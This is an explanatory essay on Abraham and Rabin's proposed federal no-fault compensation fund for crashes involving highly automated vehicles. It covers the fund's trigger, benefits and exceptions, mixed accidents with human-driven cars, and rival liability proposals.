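# Robert Rabin and Kenneth Abraham on the transition from human-driven to automated vehicle fleets

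## The 2019 proposal and the crashes it covers

Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER) is a proposed scheme for compensating people injured by self-driving vehicles in the United States. The vehicles' manufacturers would finance a federal fund, the MER Fund, which would pay the injured even if no one had driven carelessly and the vehicle had no defect. In exchange, the injured would lose most of their rights to sue. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed the plan in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, a 2019 article in the *Virginia Law Review*. Both are scholars of tort, the law under which an injured person sues whoever wrongfully caused the injury. They expected human-driven cars to share the road with the new vehicles for decades, so the plan has to deal with both.

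### The authors and their model

Kenneth Abraham, of the University of Virginia, works mainly on insurance and tort. The books listed in his University of Virginia School of Law *Curriculum Vitae* include *Distributing Risk* (1986), on insurance and public policy, and *The Liability Century* (2008), a history of insurance and tort law. Robert Rabin has taught at Stanford since 1970. Many of the publications Stanford Law School (2025) lists for him are about ways of compensating people outside the courts, including the fund for victims of the September 11 attacks and the federal program for vaccine injuries. Both men worked on an American Law Institute study of "enterprise responsibility for personal injury", published in 1991, and wrote a follow-up article with Paul Weiler in 1993. Enterprise responsibility, the idea in MER's name, was therefore more than 25 years old when they applied it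 to cars. "I'm not particularly interested in cars; it's the policy that I find interesting," Rabin said in *Stanford Law Professor Robert Rabin*, a profile in Stanford Lawyer magazine.

They had a draft, Abraham and Rabin (2018), ready by late March 2018, and the law review published the final version in March 2019. In *Commuting to Mars* (2019), a response in the review's online edition, Calo called the plan sensible for the way people use cars today but doubted that they would keep owning them. Abraham and Rabin answered in *The Future Is Almost Here* (2019) that if nobody acts, existing product liability law will govern these crashes and will handle them badly.

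Abraham and Rabin model their proposal on workers' compensation. About a century ago, American states stopped requiring injured workers to prove in court that an employer was to blame. The employer became responsible for work injuries regardless of fault, and the worker gave up the right to sue. When the Supreme Court upheld New York's version in 1917, it reasoned that workers could no longer recover as much as before but were certain to get moderate compensation quickly in every case. Abraham and Rabin call this the most far-reaching tort reform ever adopted and want to offer the same trade to people hurt by self-driving vehicles. Each state has its own workers' compensation law, as Calo pointed out, but MER would be a single federal system that overrides state law.

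### Which vehicles count

The proposal depends on a scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering society:

- Level 0: the human does all the driving.
- Level 1: a system sometimes helps with part of the driving.
- Level 2: a system does part of the driving, while the human watches the road and does the rest.
- Level 3: a system drives and watches the road in some conditions, but the human must take over when it asks.
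- Level 4: a system drives with no human standing by, but only in certain places and conditions.
- Level 5: a system drives wherever and whenever a human could.

Abraham and Rabin draw their line between Levels 3 and 4. They call vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 highly automated vehicles, or HAVs, and everything below conventional vehicles, or CVs. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a later revision of the scale, instead groups Levels 3 to 5 together as automated driving systems. Abraham and Rabin leave Level 3 out because some of its crashes will come from the automation, some from a human who took over badly or too late, and some from both. Someone would have to work out which had happened before knowing whether MER applied, and they thought that inquiry would cost more than it was worth.

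"Conventional" therefore covers both a 1998 pickup and a new car that steers itself on the highway until it signals the driver to take over. The upper boundary is unclear because one vehicle can operate at different levels of automation depending on which features are switched on. Abraham and Rabin left the exact legal test for later and suggested listing core features that must be highly or fully automated.

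### How Americans pay for car injuries now

Crashes injured about 2.4 million people in the United States in 2015, according to the federal figures in the article, and regulators linked 94 percent of crashes to human choice or error. Most claims therefore allege negligence, meaning a driver failed to take reasonable care. Compensation usually comes from the driver's liability insurance, which pays people whom the policyholder is legally liable for injuring. Victims almost never seek the driver's own assets, so the main consequence for a careless driver is a higher premium later.

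A much smaller group of claims is against manufacturers under product liability law, which requires the victim to show a defect. Manufacturing defects are fairly simple to deal with. For a design defect, the victim generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed and would have prevented or reduced the harm.

Both routes can be open after a single crash. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Rabin went through the possibilities in Stanford Law School's *Uber Self-Driving Cars, Liability, and Regulation* (2018). If the safety driver had been careless, Uber would be liable for that negligence. If the automation had failed to detect the victim, the vehicle's manufacturer and Uber could both face product liability. If darkness had hidden her in the roadway, she might be partly at fault.

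Some states add a third arrangement, auto no-fault. Crash victims there claim first from first-party insurance, which pays for the losses of the people it covers, whoever caused the crash. This is usually personal injury protection, which covers drivers and their passengers (Highway Loss Data Institute, *Personal injury protection coverage*, 2025). Victims can sue only if their costs or injuries pass a set level, called the tort threshold. In Hawaii, the threshold is more than $5,000 in medical expenses or lost income, or an injury such as permanent loss of a body part, serious disfigurement or death, according to Kiplinger's *No-Fault Car Insurance States and What Drivers Need to Know*. Twelve states had no-fault laws when that article appeared, and PropertyCasualty360 (2025) still counted about a dozen after two bills in Florida's senate failed that year.

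HAVs upset this arrangement by removing the driver, whose carelessness is the basis of most claims. That leaves the design claim, which software complicates. In Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets* (2023), Rabin said that whether a driving system had a reasonable alternative would be a highly technical question, made harder by machine learning because it keeps changing the system. He thought judges and juries were poorly equipped to answer it. He also said that the proposal remained theoretical for the time being. It is still theoretical. Puro (2026), in a profile of the tort scholar Gregory Keating, reported that the new liability regime early writers had expected has not emerged.

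### What the Fund would cover

MER would begin only once HAVs made up 25 percent of registered vehicles. From then on, the Fund would pay for bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of an HAV. Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and bystanders could all claim. A victim would have to connect the injury to the vehicle's operation but would not have to show that anything was wrong with it.

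If a pedestrian steps straight in front of an HAV, or a cyclist rides into the back of one that is properly coming to a stop, Abraham and Rabin would say the injury did not arise out of the HAV's operation, and the Fund would pay nothing. They expect such cases to be rare. But the "arise out of" requirement means that a victim's own conduct can still affect whether the Fund pays, even though MER is supposed to make that conduct mostly irrelevant.

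Like auto no-fault, MER pays without proof of fault, but the money comes from manufacturers rather than from insurance that vehicle owners buy. Rabin and Abraham preferred to charge manufacturers because an HAV's owner has no control over how it drives. A manufacturer that pays for every injury has a reason to compare that expense with the price of a safer design, and to look for ways of preventing crashes that nobody can yet prevent. The vehicle's price would also reflect the cost of injuries. MER could, however, slow the technology down. Other scholars had raised this concern about ordinary product liability, and MER makes manufacturers pay in more cases. Rabin and Abraham reply that the profits at stake are very large and that charges from a fund would be steadier than the costs of lawsuits. That may be right, but it is hard to check because they don't estimate the cost per vehicle.

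MER would be the only remedy for the injuries it covers. Someone hurt because an HAV's brakes failed could not sue the carmaker or the brake manufacturer, even with a claim that would win today. Abraham and Rabin wanted to avoid disputes over whether an injury fell under MER or could be the subject of a lawsuit. If lawsuits over ordinary parts survived, lawyers would fight over this when brakes failed and the software then failed to bring the car safely to rest, because both would have contributed.

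How much money this would save is uncertain. A 1991 RAND study cited in the article estimated that true no-fault insurance would cut transaction costs only from 33 to 26 percent. But that estimate is for ordinary car crashes. Lawsuits over the design of driving software would probably cost more to litigate, so the savings could be larger.

The scheme does not cover property damage. Vehicle owners and householders commonly insure against it already, and Abraham and Rabin would prefer to end manufacturers' tort liability for it too.

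### The exceptions

The Fund would not pay for injuries caused by the HAV owner's negligence, such as failing to install software updates, carelessly tampering with the software or neglecting maintenance. It also would not pay for injuries caused by careless manual driving, if the vehicle still allows some for limited purposes such as moving onto a repair lift. The Fund would have to prove the negligence. MER would also be unavailable if an owner had modified the vehicle in a way that caused the crash.

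These exclusions seem to apply to other victims as well as the owner. If a rental or ride-hailing company maintains its HAVs badly, Abraham and Rabin presume that an injured passenger would keep the right to sue the company. Calo's doubt about private ownership has some force here. Abraham and Rabin replied that it makes no difference who owns the vehicles, which is true of the basic duty to pay. But when one company both supplies the driving system and runs the taxis, a late software update could look like a manufacturer's failing or an owner's, and the victim's route to compensation depends on which it is. In 2023, California regulators allowed two such companies, Waymo and Cruise, to carry paying passengers around San Francisco day and night in driverless taxis.

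Two further exceptions let victims sue. They could seek punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, from a manufacturer or parts maker wherever state law allows such damages. Rabin and Abraham had in mind scandals like General Motors' faulty ignition switches and Takata's airbags, where the prospect of paying ordinary compensation had arguably not made the companies careful enough. Victims could also sue outsiders who wrongfully caused or contributed to a crash, such as a hacker, a vandal who drops something heavy from an overpass, or an authority responsible for a badly designed road, though government immunity might limit what they could recover from the authority.

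### What victims would receive

The Fund would pay medical costs without a ceiling, minus small co-payments. Abraham and Rabin suggest $25 for an office visit and no more than 10 percent of a hospital bill, capped at perhaps $1,000. The Fund would replace lost wages up to $1 million, adjusted for inflation and paid out over time. It would pay up to $500,000 for non-economic loss, mainly pain and suffering, according to a schedule of permanent or long-term injuries. The heirs of someone killed would receive up to $1 million, depending on their age and their relationship to the victim.

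Rabin and Abraham describe these figures as a working assumption and admit that the wage cap is a compromise. A 30-year-old who earned $100,000 a year and could never work again would use up the $1 million in ten years. Raising the cap would help that person, but it would also raise vehicle prices, so low-income buyers would pay more to insure the salaries of high earners. As a partial remedy, Rabin and Abraham suggest letting buyers add optional cover, up to perhaps $10 million, when they purchase a vehicle.

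Under the schedule, someone who suffers badly for several months and then recovers would be paid for medical costs and lost wages but apparently not for the pain, which a successful tort suit can cover. However, that person would not need to win a lawsuit, and auto no-fault benefits do not cover pain and suffering at all.

### Conventional, mixed and pure accidents

Abraham and Rabin sort crashes by the types of vehicle involved. A collision between two CVs is a conventional accident, and one between a CV and an HAV is a mixed accident. A pure accident involves one or more HAVs and no CV, such as two HAVs colliding, an HAV running off the road alone, or an HAV hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Who or what was driving doesn't affect the label, so a collision between a Level 3 car on autopilot and a Level 4 taxi is a mixed accident, even though software was driving both.

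Rabin and Abraham work out MER for pure accidents first because the scheme is easiest to explain there. They concede that mixed accidents will probably be more common at first, and rough arithmetic suggests the gap will be wide. If HAVs are a quarter of the fleet and any two vehicles are equally likely to collide, about 38 percent of two-vehicle crashes are mixed and about 6 percent involve two HAVs, a ratio of six to one. On the same assumption about collisions, mixed crashes outnumber crashes between HAVs until HAVs reach two-thirds of the fleet. The ratio is higher if HAVs are better at avoiding crashes and lower if they cluster in certain cities.

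Earlier reform proposals had neglected this long period, according to the draft's abstract, as reprinted in Public Citizen's *Manufacturers' liability for crashes in automated vehicles*. The bargain behind MER also fits this period worst. In a pure accident, there is usually no driver to blame, and every vehicle's manufacturer pays into the Fund. A mixed accident involves a human driver who may have been drunk or looking at a phone, and who has liability insurance for that situation. The CV's manufacturer pays nothing into the Fund for it, and the CV's occupants never chose to buy or ride in an HAV. Someone still has to decide whether those occupants may claim from the Fund, whether they keep their right to sue, and whether the people in the HAV can sue them.

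## When the new system would take effect

The new system would take effect once highly automated vehicles (HAVs) made up 25 percent of registered vehicles. Until then, Abraham and Rabin would leave every crash to tort law, including those involving HAVs.

Abraham and Rabin thought it would be unfair and politically unwise to begin MER with the first HAVs, because their makers would pay for nearly every injury, while the makers of the cars involved in most of the country's crashes would pay only when a victim proved a defect. They also expected early crashes to expose problems that nobody could fully anticipate. And because MER departs so far from existing law, they wanted to introduce it only when HAVs had become "a substantial feature of roadway activity".

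These are good reasons to wait, but they don't justify choosing 25 percent rather than 15 or 40. At 25 percent, three vehicles in four would still be CVs, whose makers would still pay only for defects. In the main text, Abraham and Rabin call the figure "not arbitrary" but also not "set in stone", a phrase Rabin repeated to Stanford Lawyer. In a footnote, they call it a "placeholder" and say that the best number depends on hard-to-predict factors, such as whether Level 4 or Level 5 vehicles come to dominate the market. These descriptions are compatible if "not arbitrary" refers to the decision to wait for a substantial share, but "placeholder" describes the number better because Abraham and Rabin don't derive it.

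The delay also fits poorly with their case for MER. If judges and juries are poorly equipped to assess driving software, that is true from the first HAV crash onward. Abraham and Rabin accept this because they think tort can cope while such cases are few. The first people hurt by HAVs would therefore have to rely on tort, the law that the two scholars consider least suited to their injuries.

### Tort law in the meantime

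Little would change for most crashes. Abraham and Rabin hoped that some of them would be prevented by technology already available for CVs, such as locks that stop a drunk driver from using the car, drowsiness warnings, and phones that block texting at the wheel. They also asked why the makers of new Level 2 and 3 cars should not be liable for leaving out controls tied to the road's speed limit.

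Abraham and Rabin doubted, however, that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, would require much of this. Critics blamed the agency's slowness on too little money from Congress, opposition from industry and a preference for recalls over writing standards. Abraham and Rabin concluded that the threat of lawsuits would have to supply part of the pressure for safer cars. Federal policy on highly automated vehicles has remained limited. In *Hit the Road, Mac*, Senate testimony for the self-driving industry, Farrah (2026) complained that companies were expanding without a federal framework.

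Abraham and Rabin use Level 3 cars to show what product liability can handle. If the alert that tells the human to take over does not work as designed, it has a manufacturing defect. The manufacturer is liable even if it took all possible care, and the victim only has to prove that the alert failed.

Now suppose the alert works, but the software doesn't predict that the human will be needed, perhaps on a narrow mountain road. The victim could argue that the manufacturer gave inadequate warnings or designed the software badly. Either way, the court would have to decide whether the system should have predicted the hazard. Engineers might disagree sharply about that, but Abraham and Rabin think courts face similar questions about the lane-drift and blind-spot alerts in Level 2 cars.

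Abraham and Rabin are less confident about crashes in which no human could have taken over in time. A child might run into the road, or the background of sky and sun might keep the car from detecting a cyclist. The cyclist would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the crash, while the technology was constantly improving. If the cyclist had been careless too, the court would also have to divide responsibility. They think existing law could stretch to cover these cases in the short term. In the 2023 interview with Stanford Law School, Rabin expected that many claims over cars with someone still in the driver's seat would still allege that person's inattention.

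A Florida case shows how a jury can divide fault between a driver and a carmaker. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. McGee settled before the verdict. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

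The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a jury that held the driver primarily responsible had no basis for punishing Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. It listed the appeal as pending that summer.

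The verdict supports Abraham and Rabin's view that tort can deal with partial automation, but the process can be slow and contentious. More than six years passed between the crash and the verdict. Electrek reported that the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. MER would not have prevented this trial, because the Model S is a CV. Farrah put the number of cars and trucks with driver assistance in the tens of millions, so similar disputes could continue long after HAVs reached 25 percent.

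States could also change the law in the meantime. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can file it again.

When no human is driving, the victim's case depends on what she can prove about the vehicle. In Reuters' *Driverless car problems are outpacing liability laws* (2023), Rabin discussed one injured woman's case. If she had done nothing wrong, he said, she "wouldn't have to show much more" than that the vehicle had behaved unreasonably and that its algorithm had a design defect. Given his doubts about how well courts can judge software, proving this could still take a long and expensive case.

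### Which vehicles would count

The Florida jury had to divide fault between human and machine. Abraham and Rabin left Level 3 cars out of MER to avoid that inquiry. Covering every crash of a Level 3 car would also have avoided it, but manufacturers would then have paid for crashes in which a human was driving badly with the automation switched off. Under their proposal, people hurt by Level 3 cars would stay in the tort system even when the software had been in full control.

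The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 therefore matters, and it is hard to draw. A robotaxi that its passengers cannot drive is clearly an HAV, but a private Level 4 car might drive itself on the highway with no human standing by and need a human driver everywhere else. If every such car counted as an HAV, the country could reach the 25 percent threshold while humans still did much of the driving. That would weaken the case for MER, which assumes that people have little or no control over HAVs.

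Abraham and Rabin suggested listing core features that must be highly automated, a test that could exclude such cars. In 2019 they thought it was too early to write the list, and they did not expect that to change before the early or mid-2020s. Electrek (2026) reported in May that most rides in Tesla's robotaxis still included a safety driver, and a count of HAVs would now need a rule for vehicles like these.

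Abraham and Rabin considered letting manufacturers settle the definition of an HAV by opting in, but decided against it. During the first five to ten years, a company could have certified a model as an HAV by accepting MER for all of that model's crashes. They feared adverse selection, meaning that the scheme would attract the riskiest vehicles. A manufacturer facing many lawsuits over one design feature might put later model years into MER to save on tort costs instead of redesigning the vehicle. Abraham and Rabin would reconsider if the technology made this risk minimal.

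Their plan for financing the Fund increases the danger. According to Stanford Lawyer, manufacturers would at first pay according to their market share, and only later according to the injuries their own vehicles caused. In the early years, a company with a dangerous model could therefore leave much of the cost to its competitors. Charging each company for its own claims from the start would reduce that temptation, but a new model has little claims history to base the charge on.

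### How far away 25 percent is

HAVs make up far less than a quarter of the fleet. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 1,500 vehicles in May 2025 and roughly 2,500 that November, according to S&P Global (2025). EVMagz reported that data Waymo submitted to federal regulators in December showed 3,067 vehicles. Electrek (2026) still put Waymo's fleet at roughly 3,000 after the company's expansion in Miami the following spring.

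The United States has roughly 285 million registered vehicles, and Waymo's fleet is about 0.001 percent of them, or one in 93,000. If other companies together ran twice as many driverless vehicles as Waymo, the combined share would be about 0.003 percent.

To reach 25 percent, the country would need about 71 million HAVs. Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year. If every one were an HAV from now on, the country would reach the trigger in about four and a half years.

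The country would take much longer to reach the trigger if HAV sales rose gradually. Suppose HAVs are 5 percent of sales in the first year, 10 percent in the second and so on. Total HAV sales after *n* years are then 16 million × 0.05 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*). That comes to about 62 million after 12 years and 73 million after 13, so the country would reach the trigger in the thirteenth year, when HAVs were 65 percent of sales. This calculation assumes that the fleet stays the same size and that nobody scraps an HAV. Scrapping would push the date back.

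If the first of those years were 2027, the trigger would come in 2039. Even that date is optimistic, because 5 percent of sales is 800,000 vehicles, about 260 times Waymo's fleet. If the fleet doubled every year from 3,000, it would reach 71 million in between 14 and 15 years.

Abraham and Rabin wrote that the mixed period might last another thirty years or so, and they cited three forecasts that differ widely:

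- Morgan Stanley estimated in 2013 that high-level automation would reach every vehicle in two decades.
- Prateek Bansal and Kara Kockelman, writing in 2017, put adoption by 2045 at 24.8 percent on conservative assumptions and 87.2 percent on optimistic ones.
- Todd Litman estimated in 2018 that HAVs would make up 40 to 60 percent of the fleet by the 2050s.

Morgan Stanley's forecast now looks unattainable. At 16 million sales a year, replacing the whole fleet would take about 18 years even if nobody bought another CV. Bansal and Kockelman's conservative estimate would put the country almost exactly at the trigger in 2045. That seems more realistic than the date implied by a gradual rise beginning in 2027, which is six years earlier.

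In the Stanford Law School interview, Rabin predicted that a fairly small number of serious incidents would lead regulators, or the companies themselves, to retreat hastily from automated vehicles. He expected conventional vehicles to remain prominent for many years.

Registrations are also an imperfect measure of how much of the driving HAVs do. Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February. Its fleet of about 3,000 vehicles therefore averaged about 19 rides per vehicle per day, far more than an ordinary private car makes. If each HAV drove five times as many miles as the average CV, HAVs would account for a quarter of all miles when they were only about 6 percent of registered vehicles. On the gradual path above, that would happen in the seventh year rather than the thirteenth.

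The trigger would therefore come late if most HAVs were taxis, as Calo expects. A trigger based on the share of miles driven would better match Abraham and Rabin's reason for waiting, that HAVs at first contribute little to the accident toll. That share would still overstate HAVs' contribution if they crash less often per mile than CVs.

### Other ways to handle the transition

Calo doubts that anyone can design the right law so far ahead. He recalls in *Commuting to Mars* that in the 1990s the Department of Transportation expected automated cars to follow virtual rails built into the road, and funded an acclaimed demonstration in 1997. Cars with their own sensors prevailed instead. If the earlier approach had succeeded, a scheme built around manufacturers' design decisions would have been of limited use. Calo thinks the technology is now fairly predictable but people's use of it isn't, and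 he would leave state legislatures and courts free to experiment.

Abraham and Rabin reply that the 25 percent condition is meant to provide "ample time" to see how transportation develops. The condition answers part of Calo's objection, because states would keep their own tort law until the country reached the 25 percent threshold.

Whether Congress could use what it learned depends on when it passed the law. Calo reads the proposal as calling for legislation once HAVs reach 25 percent, which would let Congress learn from many years of crashes. But Abraham and Rabin discuss "adopting and activating" MER as separate steps, which suggests that Congress would pass it first and let it take effect later. Manufacturers would then have advance notice, but Congress would have defined HAVs and set the benefits long before it knew how people used the vehicles, and it would have to amend the law to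 correct any mistakes.

Mark Geistfeld, another tort scholar, would keep product liability during the transition but limit it. As Abraham and Rabin describe his proposal, a manufacturer would not be liable for design defects if testing before sale showed that its vehicle was at least twice as safe as conventional ones and if it warned buyers about the remaining risks. He intends this comparison to apply only until automated vehicles become the norm.

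Abraham and Rabin consider this too lenient because they expect HAVs to pass easily. Recent industry figures support that expectation. Farrah gave San Francisco injury-crash rates of 0.87 per million miles for Waymo and 8.04 for human drivers, which would make Waymo about nine times as safe on that measure. A manufacturer could do far worse than Waymo and still qualify for Geistfeld's protection. The people its vehicles injured would have no design claim and, unlike under MER, no fund to pay them.

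Abraham and Rabin also object that courts don't excuse a bad design just because it is better than an obsolete one. A chainsaw's guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard. This argument is weaker during the transition, when people will still be buying CVs and will have a real choice between the two kinds of vehicle.

Kyle Logue, a law professor writing for the Cato Institute, would avoid both the trigger and the line between Levels 3 and 4. He would make carmakers responsible for injuries and property damage from every crash of their vehicles, whether a human, a computer or both were driving. The rule would apply to every car sold after the law took effect. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, though they would probably recover only economic losses. Makers of safer vehicles would pay less in claims, so driverless cars would gain a price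 advantage if they crashed less.

At current sales, Logue's rule would cover a quarter of the fleet in about four and a half years, even if nobody bought an HAV. But it would also make carmakers pay for crashes caused by drunk and distracted driving, which they control much less than they control driving software. Tesla similarly argued in the Florida case that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Logue answers that carmakers would shift much of the cost to auto insurers by contract, and that the insurers would then have more reason to reward careful driving with lower premiums.

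He leaves open how long a carmaker would stay responsible for a vehicle and how low-income families would afford one. If the law exempted older cars, only the price of new cars would include the full cost of accidents. Some owners would presumably keep their old cars longer, which would slow the spread of HAVs. Cars under two different regimes would also still share the roads, and someone would have to decide who pays when a newly covered car hits an exempt one.

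## Who pays when a conventional and an automated vehicle collide

Both Logue's rule and manufacturer enterprise responsibility (MER) would leave two legal regimes on the same roads. Most vehicles would still be conventional when the MER Fund opened, so many of the crashes it handled would involve both conventional and automated vehicles.

### How common mixed accidents would be

The earlier estimate for a fleet that is one-quarter HAVs assumed that vehicles meet at random and all crash equally often. Under the same assumptions, if HAVs are a share *p* of the fleet, then (1 − *p*)² of two-vehicle crashes involve two CVs, 2*p*(1 − *p*) involve one of each, and *p*² involve two HAVs. These formulas only illustrate how the mix would change as *p* grows, and Abraham and Rabin make no such calculation.

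| HAV share of the fleet | Two CVs | Mixed | Two HAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 56.25% | 37.5% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 6.25% | 37.5% | 56.25% |

Abraham and Rabin expect mixed accidents to decline as HAVs replace CVs. In this model, these accidents become more common until HAVs are half the fleet, and don't fall back to their starting level until HAVs are three-quarters of it. On the gradual path described earlier, HAVs would be 65 percent of new sales when MER began, and that share would keep rising by 5 points a year. HAVs would make up half the fleet about five and a half years after MER began, and three-quarters after about ten years. Safer HAVs would mean fewer mixed accidents at every stage, but the number would still peak at the halfway point.

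The cost of mixed accidents per HAV, however, falls steadily from the start, even while the total is rising. This is because three-quarters of the vehicles an HAV might hit are CVs when MER begins, but only half are at the halfway point.

### Three options for people in the CV

Abraham and Rabin consider three ways to treat a driver or passenger hurt in a CV when an HAV is also involved.

Keeping tort law for these collisions would change the least. To recover from the HAV's side, the injured person would usually have to prove a manufacturing or design defect in the HAV, because its owner would rarely have been negligent. If the claim succeeded, the manufacturer or a parts maker would pay. Suits over brakes and other ordinary parts would continue much as they do now, but suits over the driving system would bring back the technical disputes that MER is meant to end. Manufacturers would have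 a reason to remove defects that victims could prove, but much less reason to prevent other crashes.

Under the second option, people in the CV would claim from the MER Fund and lose their right to sue. They would only have to show that the injury arose out of the HAV's operation, whoever was at fault. Manufacturers would pay through their charges, and HAV buyers through higher prices. Manufacturers would have a reason to develop technology that avoids collisions with CVs, including those that nobody can yet prevent. This incentive would be weaker in the early years, when charges would depend on market share.

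The last option is compulsory first-party insurance. CV owners would have to buy cover for injuries in crashes with HAVs, with the same benefits as MER, and people in the CV would again lose their right to sue. Abraham and Rabin call this "highly targeted first-party auto no-fault". CV owners would pay for their own protection, without a subsidy from HAV buyers. But manufacturers would escape the cost of injuries that their technology had partly caused, and would lose the extra incentive to avoid crashes with CVs. Some CV owners would also fail to buy the insurance.

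Abraham and Rabin do not choose among the three options. Their arguments tend to favor access to MER, the only one for which they answer objections and suggest adjustments. It also best fits their aim of making manufacturers pay for crashes that better technology might prevent. In their conclusion, though, they say it makes sense to begin addressing mixed accidents "with the doctrinal tools in tort that we have at hand". They may mean only the years before MER begins, when tort would govern every crash anyway, but the passage could also support keeping tort for mixed accidents for a while afterward.

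### The objections to MER access

One objection is that people in CVs would not have paid for MER, while HAV buyers would pay for it through the price of their vehicles. Abraham and Rabin reply that pedestrians and HAV passengers would not have paid either. In auto no-fault states, a vehicle owner's insurance already covers passengers and pedestrians who paid nothing toward it.

The comparison with pedestrians is not entirely convincing. A pedestrian poses little danger to anyone in an HAV, while a CV owner has put a human-driven car on the road and would receive free insurance against some of the consequences. Abraham and Rabin suggest a temporary tax credit that would refund part of the extra price to HAV buyers and be phased out as CVs became rarer. Taxpayers, including CV owners, would finance it. The phase-out makes sense for each buyer because the cost of mixed accidents per HAV falls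 from the start, but the total cost of those accidents could keep rising for years after MER began.

Another objection is that some claimants would have caused the crash themselves. Abraham and Rabin call this "a powerful concern". They think HAVs should ideally be able to avoid drunk and distracted drivers, just as they should avoid a pedestrian who runs into the street, but they accept that some of these crashes will be unavoidable. As a compromise, they would apply the "arising out of the operation" test so that the Fund would not pay if a CV driver had been egregiously negligent and the HAV had played only a minimal part in the crash. Their examples are a CV rear-ending a nearly stopped HAV and reckless, drunken driving.

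A driver who was merely careless would still be covered, so the Fund would have to decide how bad the driving was and how much the HAV contributed. That would bring back some of the inquiry into fault that MER is supposed to avoid. The compromise would also apparently deny a blameless passenger in the CV access to the Fund, along with the driver, if the injuries did not arise out of the HAV's operation. Read literally, the test could exclude a passenger in the HAV too. Abraham and Rabin surely don't intend that, and Congress could prevent it by applying the exclusion only to the negligent driver.

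The third objection, from the opposite direction, is that people in CVs never agreed to buy or ride in an HAV, so they should not lose their right to sue. Abraham and Rabin answer that payment without proof of fault or defect is generous compensation for losing that right. They add that the right will be worth less as HAVs improve, because fewer crashes will involve wrongdoing on the HAV's side.

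The exchange would benefit some victims and could hurt others. A careless CV driver with no valid claim would gain a great deal. Someone badly hurt by a provable defect could lose money, because MER caps compensation for lost wages and for pain and suffering. A CV passenger whose own driver caused the crash might also give up a strong claim, since Abraham and Rabin do not say that suits between people in the same CV would survive.

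### People in the HAV

Abraham and Rabin prefer that people hurt in the HAV claim from MER and be barred from suing the CV driver, even if that driver's negligence caused the crash. They want to move victims of HAV crashes into "an exclusively MER system" as far as possible while both kinds of vehicle are on the road.

This rule fits awkwardly with the exceptions to MER. An HAV passenger could still sue a vandal or a road authority, but not a drunk CV driver. The difference has a practical reason, which is that careless drivers cause far more crashes than vandals do, and allowing suits against those drivers would preserve much of the present system. But the rule would save the CV driver's liability insurer money at the expense of HAV manufacturers.

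If Congress would not abolish these suits, Abraham and Rabin would let people in the HAV sue a negligent CV driver for losses that MER had not paid. The Fund would still pay first, so manufacturers would keep their incentive to prevent crashes. Abraham and Rabin compare this arrangement to the threshold for suing in a no-fault state and expect only the most serious cases to reach court.

There could be more suits than Rabin and Abraham expect, depending on which unpaid losses people can sue for. A passenger who recovered fully would apparently get nothing from MER for pain, and could sue for it unless the law limited these suits to medical costs and wages.

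The right to sue is of little use if nobody can find the driver. *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (Focal News, 2026) reports that, in four years of police records, the other driver had fled in 43 of 88 crashes. Waymo disputes that its vehicles are especially prone to such crashes. For passengers in these cases, a claim on the Fund would be far more useful than a lawsuit.

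### One crash under each rule

Suppose manufacturer enterprise responsibility (MER) has already begun, and the driver of a conventional vehicle (CV) is looking at a phone and hits a highly automated vehicle (HAV). The CV driver has $120,000 in medical costs and lost wages, and a passenger in the HAV loses $1.3 million in wages.

| Injured person and rule | What the person must show | Who pays | Result |
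|---|---|---|---|
| CV driver, tort kept | A defect in the HAV that helped cause the injury | The manufacturer or parts maker, if the suit succeeds | Probably nothing |
| CV driver, access to MER | The injury arose out of the HAV's operation | The Fund | $120,000 minus small co-payments, or nothing if the exclusion applies |
| CV driver, first-party insurance | The injury arose out of the HAV's operation | The CV owner's insurer | $120,000 minus small co-payments, if the owner bought the cover |
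| HAV passenger, suits abolished | The injury arose out of the HAV's operation | The Fund | $1 million, leaving $300,000 unpaid |
| HAV passenger, fallback rule | The same, and the driver's negligence for the remainder | The Fund, then the CV driver's liability insurer | $1 million, plus up to $300,000 |

The CV driver's access to MER could depend on where the HAV was. If it was crossing an intersection at normal speed, the Fund would probably pay, because distraction alone does not seem to meet the test for exclusion. If it was waiting at a red light, the crash would closely resemble Abraham and Rabin's rear-end example, and the driver might get nothing. First-party insurance could produce the same dispute, because it too would cover accidents "arising out of the operation" of an HAV.

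Under the preferred rule, the passenger would lose $300,000 unless optional extra coverage applied. Under the fallback, the passenger could sue for that amount but would probably collect no more than the limit of the driver's liability policy. Under present tort law, the passenger could sue the driver for the full $1.3 million and for pain and suffering, but would usually collect no more than the same policy limit. The passenger could therefore be better off with $1 million from the Fund than with a right to sue for more.

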